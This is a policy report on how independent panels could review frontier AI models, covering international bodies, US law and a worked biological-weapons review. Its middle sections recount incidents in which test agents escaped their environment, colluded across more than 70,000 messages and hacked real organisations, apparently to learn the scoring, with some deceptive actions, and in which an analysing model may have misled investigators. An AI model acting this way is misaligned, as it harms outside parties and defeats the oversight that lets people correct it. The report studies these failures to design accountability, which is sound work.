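*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), a September investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the panel has close ties to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the newspaper, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest.

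A tie to a donor is usually a weaker conflict of interest than a job at the company. If a foundation has put money into an AI developer and also gives grants to a university institute, the institute's scientists do not profit when the developer does, but they might be reluctant to offend the foundation. How much this matters depends on who receives the money and how much of their work it pays for, which outsiders could judge from detailed declarations. An acknowledged conflict does not prove that anyone biased a conclusion, but the UN would have been in a better position if it had published the declarations before a newspaper started investigating.

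The panel also depends on the UN itself. Member states did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for influence over AI policy. Tucker and colleagues write that the secretariat is housed there anyway, and recommend a firewall between the secretariat and the scientists.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which summarizes the science on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks, and methods for reducing them. It makes no policy recommendations. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with about 100 experts contributing to each.

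Governments and international organisations nominate the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. For the first edition, these were 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries. The nominees comment on drafts, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers have the final say. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Governments can object to the AI report's text but cannot veto it, which probably makes it franker, though officials may feel less bound by it.

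| | EU scientific panel | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | European Commission | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The chair and writers, with governments nominating advisers |
| Main evidence | Published research, and company documents if the AI Office agrees | Published research | Published research |
| Can it lead to a test of a particular model? | Yes, through an alert | No | No |

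A government can use the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report to learn what researchers know about AI and biological weapons. Neither examines individual models, so a government can't use them to determine whether a model released last month is safe.

The three bodies do not provide three independent opinions, because Bengio sits on the EU panel and leads the other two, and all three read much of the same research. If they agree that a risk is serious, a large part of that agreement may come from shared sources.

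Some governments want an international body that would do more than summarise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed an initiative, led by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 other countries, to create a body that would monitor AI safety. Such a body would need access to examine particular models, and companies or their home governments can refuse it. Most frontier developers are in the United States, which opposes international regulation.

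### Outside review in the United States

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a classified system for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participation is voluntary, and developers who take part are asked to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

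This review comes from outside the company, but nobody independent of the government takes part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, but they depend on the Defense Department for money rather than on AI developers, so they would be a more convincing check on the companies than on the government.

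Companies have also made promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has described the signatories' commitment as acting responsibly and in the interest of the American people and the world. That is too general for any panel to judge whether a company has kept it. Anthropic's promises included stronger outside assessment, which is more useful, but its value depends on who chooses the assessors, what they may see and whether they can publish, as METR's changing terms at Anthropic showed.

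The US government has already ordered a company to disable AI models without using a panel. In June 2026, an export-control directive from the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and officials reversed it after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues, who recount the episode, object that both decisions were a matter of executive discretion, with no statutory process. The government showed that it can act much faster than the EU, which has a detailed procedure but had not yet required any company to restrict a model. But because the government published no finding, outsiders could not judge whether the models had been too dangerous in June or had become safe 18 days later.

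State laws require disclosure more than review. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. An earlier California bill would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

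New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither state requires an independent panel to examine a model before its release. The laws could still help such a panel, because it would need to know what a company promised in order to judge whether the company did it.

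### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say they promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods secret. They also say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

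There were good reasons to tell a government first. Each additional person who knows the method could leak it, and publishing the details would have helped attackers before anyone could replace the affected systems. The companies do not expect to finish moving to the newer standards until the first half of 2027.

The announcement nevertheless followed a confusing week, described in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). That Wednesday, the NSA urged organisations to upgrade their encryption faster, citing private disclosures by AI companies. The same day, it and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

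A different discovery that week was much easier to judge because Anthropic described it in published papers. It was a theoretical attack on some of the newer standards, which Anthropic had announced on the Monday. Independent cryptographers could read the papers, and they said the attack was not practical. The public has to rely on the companies and the US government for information about the secret weaknesses. The NSA's call for faster upgrades suggests that it took the companies' disclosures seriously, but outsiders cannot check its reasons.

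No independent panel had a defined part in any of this. The NSA probably knows more about cryptography than any panel would, but it also breaks codes, so a foreign bank might reasonably wonder whether the agency was telling it everything. A few cryptographers with security clearance, appointed in advance and employed by neither the companies nor the NSA, could have read the evidence in private and answered a narrow question, such as "Does the public timetable for replacing these systems match the danger?" They could have published a one-word answer without revealing the method. Without such a group, the government would have had to find and clear its members during the emergency, when it had little time and a strong reason to limit how many people knew.

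The EU's panel could not easily have filled the gap. In their statement, the companies mention telling only the US government, and the panel cannot issue an alert about a discovery it has not heard of. The AI Office could demand the details now, but that demand would face the same legal doubt as in the hacking cases, because the models were unreleased and the discovery came from research. Even if the companies complied, the confidentiality rules would let only three of the panel's 60 members read the answer.

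## Opening a review of an AI system after an incident or complaint

The residents of the Ohio Valley knew they had drunk contaminated water, and they could demand answers through a lawsuit. If an AI model makes it easier to build a biological weapon, people in every country are at risk, and before an attack none of them can show they are in more danger than anyone else. No local council has power over the developer either. A review will therefore usually have to start another way, such as after an incident, through a lawsuit, by order of a regulator or in response to a petition.

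### Four ways to start a review

An incident at least has identifiable victims. The outside organisations that AI agents hacked in 2026 could go to the police or sue, but they had no right to an independent investigation. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, wrote that the problem for American lawmakers is how to deal with serious incidents in testing and training that do not threaten an imminent catastrophe.

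One model is aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board has for decades been required to investigate civil accidents in the United States. Aircraft makers supply technical staff but do not write the conclusions. Courts cannot use the Board's conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that the public would be furious if a manufacturer limited the scope of a crash investigation as OpenAI had limited the review of its agents.

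A lawsuit can be filed without a recent accident. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unfair business practices and on warnings from the companies' own executives. The practices it alleges are unlawful include developing superintelligence and the recursive self-improvement of AI systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims when the article appeared, a day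 after the filing.

If the case survives, the nonprofits could obtain internal documents, and the judge could appoint neutral experts, as Judge Pointer did in the breast implant litigation. The two sides could also settle and choose a panel together, though the companies have less reason to do so than DuPont had. DuPont's settlement protected it from many residents' claims for compensation, but these nonprofits are seeking an injunction and cannot waive anyone else's right to sue.

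Much of their case is also unsuitable for a panel. Both sides agree that AI could cause a catastrophe, so they will largely argue about whether the law lets the companies run that risk. But they disagree about some facts. According to the complaint, developers have no reliable way to control their systems, whereas Anthropic argues in its risk reports that the risk from its models is low. A panel could examine that disagreement one model at a time.

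A regulator can demand evidence without first winning in court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

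The inquiry could end in no action, a lawsuit, or an order that the company accepts without a trial. Such an order can require outside review. In 2019, for example, the FTC required Facebook to have an independent assessor check its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. But the FTC is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it is better placed to find out whether a company told the truth about its safeguards than whether a model is too dangerous to sell.

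Legislators can also question a company. Senator Josh Hawley began a subcommittee investigation of OpenAI and sent the company 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote separately. Capitol Releases (2026) published a letter with the same deadline as Blumenthal's, which includes a question about whether OpenAI restricted the information available to its outside reviewers. Senators can embarrass a company and subpoena its records, but they cannot make it change a model without passing a law.

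Petitions are the least developed route. Two affected people can complain to the World Bank's Inspection Panel, but the general public has no equivalent for AI. In the EU, companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the AI Act, and the scientific panel can issue a qualified alert. A wider right to petition would attract complaints from rivals and from people with no evidence. A convener could require petitioners to name the model and the suspected ability, and to submit their evidence privately because publishing it might help an attacker. The convener could then have ten days to accept or refuse the petition and publish its reasons.

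### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At least a week passed after the first misbehaviour before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

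In a proposal for investigating such incidents, published on 28 July, METR wanted developers to keep systematic records of them and independent researchers to lead or closely review the investigation of the worst. The investigators would ask which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. METR thought this could take weeks or months, but that a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner.

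OpenAI agreed to an investigation the next day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice when their data proved incomplete.

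| What METR proposed in July | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Read complete records of the incident | About 1,300 unredacted transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Spoke to nine researchers in some depth |
| Find the cause in training | Out of scope |
| Assess safeguards and planned fixes | Out of scope |
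| Ask whether the agents would have done worse | Out of scope |

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July and limited the review to seven questions, including one it had requested on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. It could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. In return, the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. This is useful because readers can at least tell whether the reviewers think something important is missing.

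Readers of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected strongly to these terms. One said that the team was far too small and should have investigated the agents' intrusions into OpenAI's own systems. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the same people again. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this concern influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

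The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models and delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The researchers could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A panel could reduce this risk by having models from two or three developers analyse the same records and checking the passages where the models disagree.

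Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July it announced that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In August it found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. Those transcripts came to light while Anthropic was assembling material for METR's review, which had not yet properly begun. A much larger search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no other case as serious.

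Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After more work, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When investigators reran part of the worst incident with clearer signs that the target was real, the model, Mythos 5, still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had made its first statement quickly to warn people, and a review that ended with that statement would have attributed most of the problem to faulty test equipment.

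METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than its agreement with OpenAI. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. Anthropic has published its own assessment and a full transcript of the worst incident. METR's *Updates* (2026) listed no report on these incidents by 5 November, though the list also omits the August report on OpenAI. It includes a later three-week exercise at OpenAI that covered some of what the August terms left out, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee found new weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its agents.

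### How much a reviewer can conclude

A panel that has six days with selected transcripts and a panel that has eight weeks with open access can both produce a report called independent, but the first report justifies less confidence. Two papers from January 2026 suggest ways to label the difference.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company.

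| Level | Basis for the audit | Example of a conclusion it could support |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely the company's own information, mostly about one system | "If what we were told is accurate, this model's safeguards work as described." |
| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at the whole organisation | "The company's records and practices support its claims." |
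| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across all relevant systems and processes | "We confirmed the important claims ourselves." |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception | "The company is not hiding anything that would change our answer." |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and they want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. Nobody can yet audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. The August investigation at OpenAI would probably count as AAL-1, because the company chose the period and supplied the data.

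They also propose that each conclusion should list its assumptions and lapse when one stops being true. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. To prevent capture, auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a developer, and a separate body would audit the auditors. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI companies or might do so, and that would gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to have the separate body, but not a reason to dismiss the scale.

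*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies testers' access into three levels, which combine access to the model itself with information about it. The paper also considers how much time testers have, which in practice ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days.

At AL1, testers can send the model questions and read its answers, but they learn little about how the developer built or tested it. Charnock and colleagues think this may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. If testers obtain dangerous help at AL1, that counts fully against the model, but failing to obtain any is weak evidence that the model is safe.

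At AL2, for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors, testers receive substantial information and can see some of the model's internal numbers, which may include the probability it gives to each possible next word. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 1% of the time, someone who sees only its choices might need hundreds of attempts to notice, but someone who sees the probabilities can read the 1% directly. Seeing the probabilities therefore makes a negative result stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability being tested.

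AL3 gives testers full access to the model and comprehensive information. They can train it further, for instance to stop it refusing, and examine its internal activity for signs that it is failing on purpose. If a skilled team with AL3 access and enough time still cannot get useful help from a model, a panel could reasonably report that the model probably lacks the ability. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for large jumps in capability and when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

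The two scales measure different things. Testers could have AL3 access to a model and still be working at AAL-1 if they had only the company's word that customers use the same model.

More access also means more people could leak something. Testers might reveal how to get round a model's safeguards, or accidentally carry one company's technical secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and logs of who opened what, all of which other industries use. These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own that year, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

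### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, five biologists claim that Model M, which its developer released to the public last month, gives people with basic laboratory training real help in making a known biological weapon. The developer replies that its filters block such requests, and that anything they let through is already in textbooks. A government agency accepts the biologists' petition. The agency has the legal power to compel access to the model and restrict its sale.

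In its charge, the agency asks the panel, "With the safeguards now in use, does Model M make people with basic laboratory training substantially more likely to produce a workable plan for a known biological weapon than they would be with the internet and older models?" It then asks the same question about a user who gets past the filters. The agency defines "substantially" as at least doubling the proportion of people who succeed, and it sets this threshold before anyone sees a result. The charge refers to a "plan" because the developer could fairly object that a plan is not a weapon, and the panel's public summary would have to make the same distinction.

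The panel has seven members: three biologists with practical experience of growing and handling pathogens, two specialists in testing AI models, a statistician, and a chair from another safety field such as aviation. The biologists who complained and the developer each have two days to strike up to five names from a standing list of about 40. A lottery within each speciality then fills the seats. The deadline prevents either side from stalling, and the lottery makes it hard for the agency to choose friendly members. Anyone who has worked for a frontier developer or taken money from one in the past two years is ineligible.

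That rule makes it harder to find enough qualified people, especially for the two AI specialist seats. The agency could borrow testers from government bodies such as the UK's AISI, and let former company staff answer the panel's questions without voting. If the agency still could not fill the seats, a shorter exclusion period with full public disclosure would be better than a panel that did not know how to test a model.

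Security clearances often take months, so the agency must clear everyone on the list in advance. All seven members then read the same evidence, unlike the members of the EU's panel. The government could deny clearances to scientists it dislikes, so the agency should have to publish how many people it refuses and let them appeal to a judge.

**Access.** The panel needs AL3, because finding no evidence at a lower level that the model helps with the dangerous task would be weak evidence that it doesn't. The panel also needs the developer's own test results, a version of the model that does not refuse, and records of attempts to evade the filters. Its technical staff compare a digital fingerprint of the model they receive with that of the model serving customers. To limit leaks, they work on the developer's premises or in a government laboratory, and no copies leave the building. In the panel's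 trial, volunteers plan a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed for the dangerous one, so they never receive dangerous instructions.

**The 60-day clock.** The C8 Science Panel took seven years, by which time the developer would have replaced Model M many times.

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Choose members, publish the charge, decide on interim restrictions |
| 6–15 | Read the developer's evidence and check its account of how an attack could happen |
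| 10–40 | Two separate teams test the model and its filters while volunteers take part in a trial |
| 41–50 | Experts grade the plans without knowing who had help from Model M |
| 51–57 | Both sides check the draft for factual errors |
| 60 | Publish |

Sixty days is a short time for this review, since the OpenAI investigation took four weeks to answer seven narrow questions with the company's cooperation. The deadline also limits the size of the trial. Suppose 20% of people without Model M produce a workable plan and the model doubles this to 40%. With 40 volunteers in each group, the panel should expect 8 successes without the model and 16 with it. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0 to 40 percentage points, and the trial would miss statistical significance about half the time. With 80 in each group, it would detect the effect about 80% of the time.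 The agency could recruit volunteers beforehand, but the panel would still need to combine the trial with the testers' results and its members' knowledge of laboratory work.

Sixty days may also be too long if a new version of Model M appears on day 45. The agency should therefore apply a finding of substantial help to the new version unless the developer disproves it, but it should not carry over a reassuring finding.

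**The standard of proof.** The panel answers each question according to what is more likely than not, and also gives a probability. "About 55%" and "about 95%" would both mean yes, but officials might order stronger filters in the first case and withdraw the model in the second. The developer would probably call 55% too weak a basis for any order, while the biologists would call 30% alarming when the possible harm is an epidemic. Both are arguments about how much risk to accept, so the agency should decide in advance which probability justifies which measure.

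The panel writes two reports. The public one sets out the charge, the members, the access they had, their answers, any dissent, and how far the conclusions depend on secret evidence. The confidential one contains the test questions, the model's answers and the ways around its filters. It goes to the agency and to a few of the developer's security staff, so that the developer can fix the weaknesses. The developer may ask for redactions but may not impose them, and a judge with clearance settles disagreements. Outsiders would still have to trust the panel on the most sensitive points, so a second group from the standing list could read the confidential report and state publicly whether its contents support the conclusions.

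**Interim restrictions.** The agency has to decide whether to restrict Model M during the 60 days. Suppose it thinks that leaving a dangerous model unrestricted for that long would be nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one. If *p* is the probability that the biologists are right, restricting the model has the lower expected harm when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 10%. If leaving a dangerous model unrestricted were 99 times as bad, the threshold would fall to 1%. Almost any complaint from a competent scientist would then meet it, and a rival company could exploit that.

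The agency can limit the harm from a mistaken order by keeping the restriction narrow. It could order the developer to block most biology questions from the general public, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5, while approved laboratories keep their access. The order would expire on day 60 unless the agency renewed it and published its reasons. Developers sometimes restrict themselves after an incident, but they also decide when to lift the restrictions. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models in the summer of 2026 and resumed them before it had completed its full investigation, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

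None of this would work if the developer had published Model M for anyone to download. The agency could stop official distribution, but people could remove the filters from the copies they already had and keep using them. Officials would then mainly use the panel's finding to decide how urgently to strengthen other defences, such as screening DNA orders, and whether to allow the developer to publish its next model in the same way.
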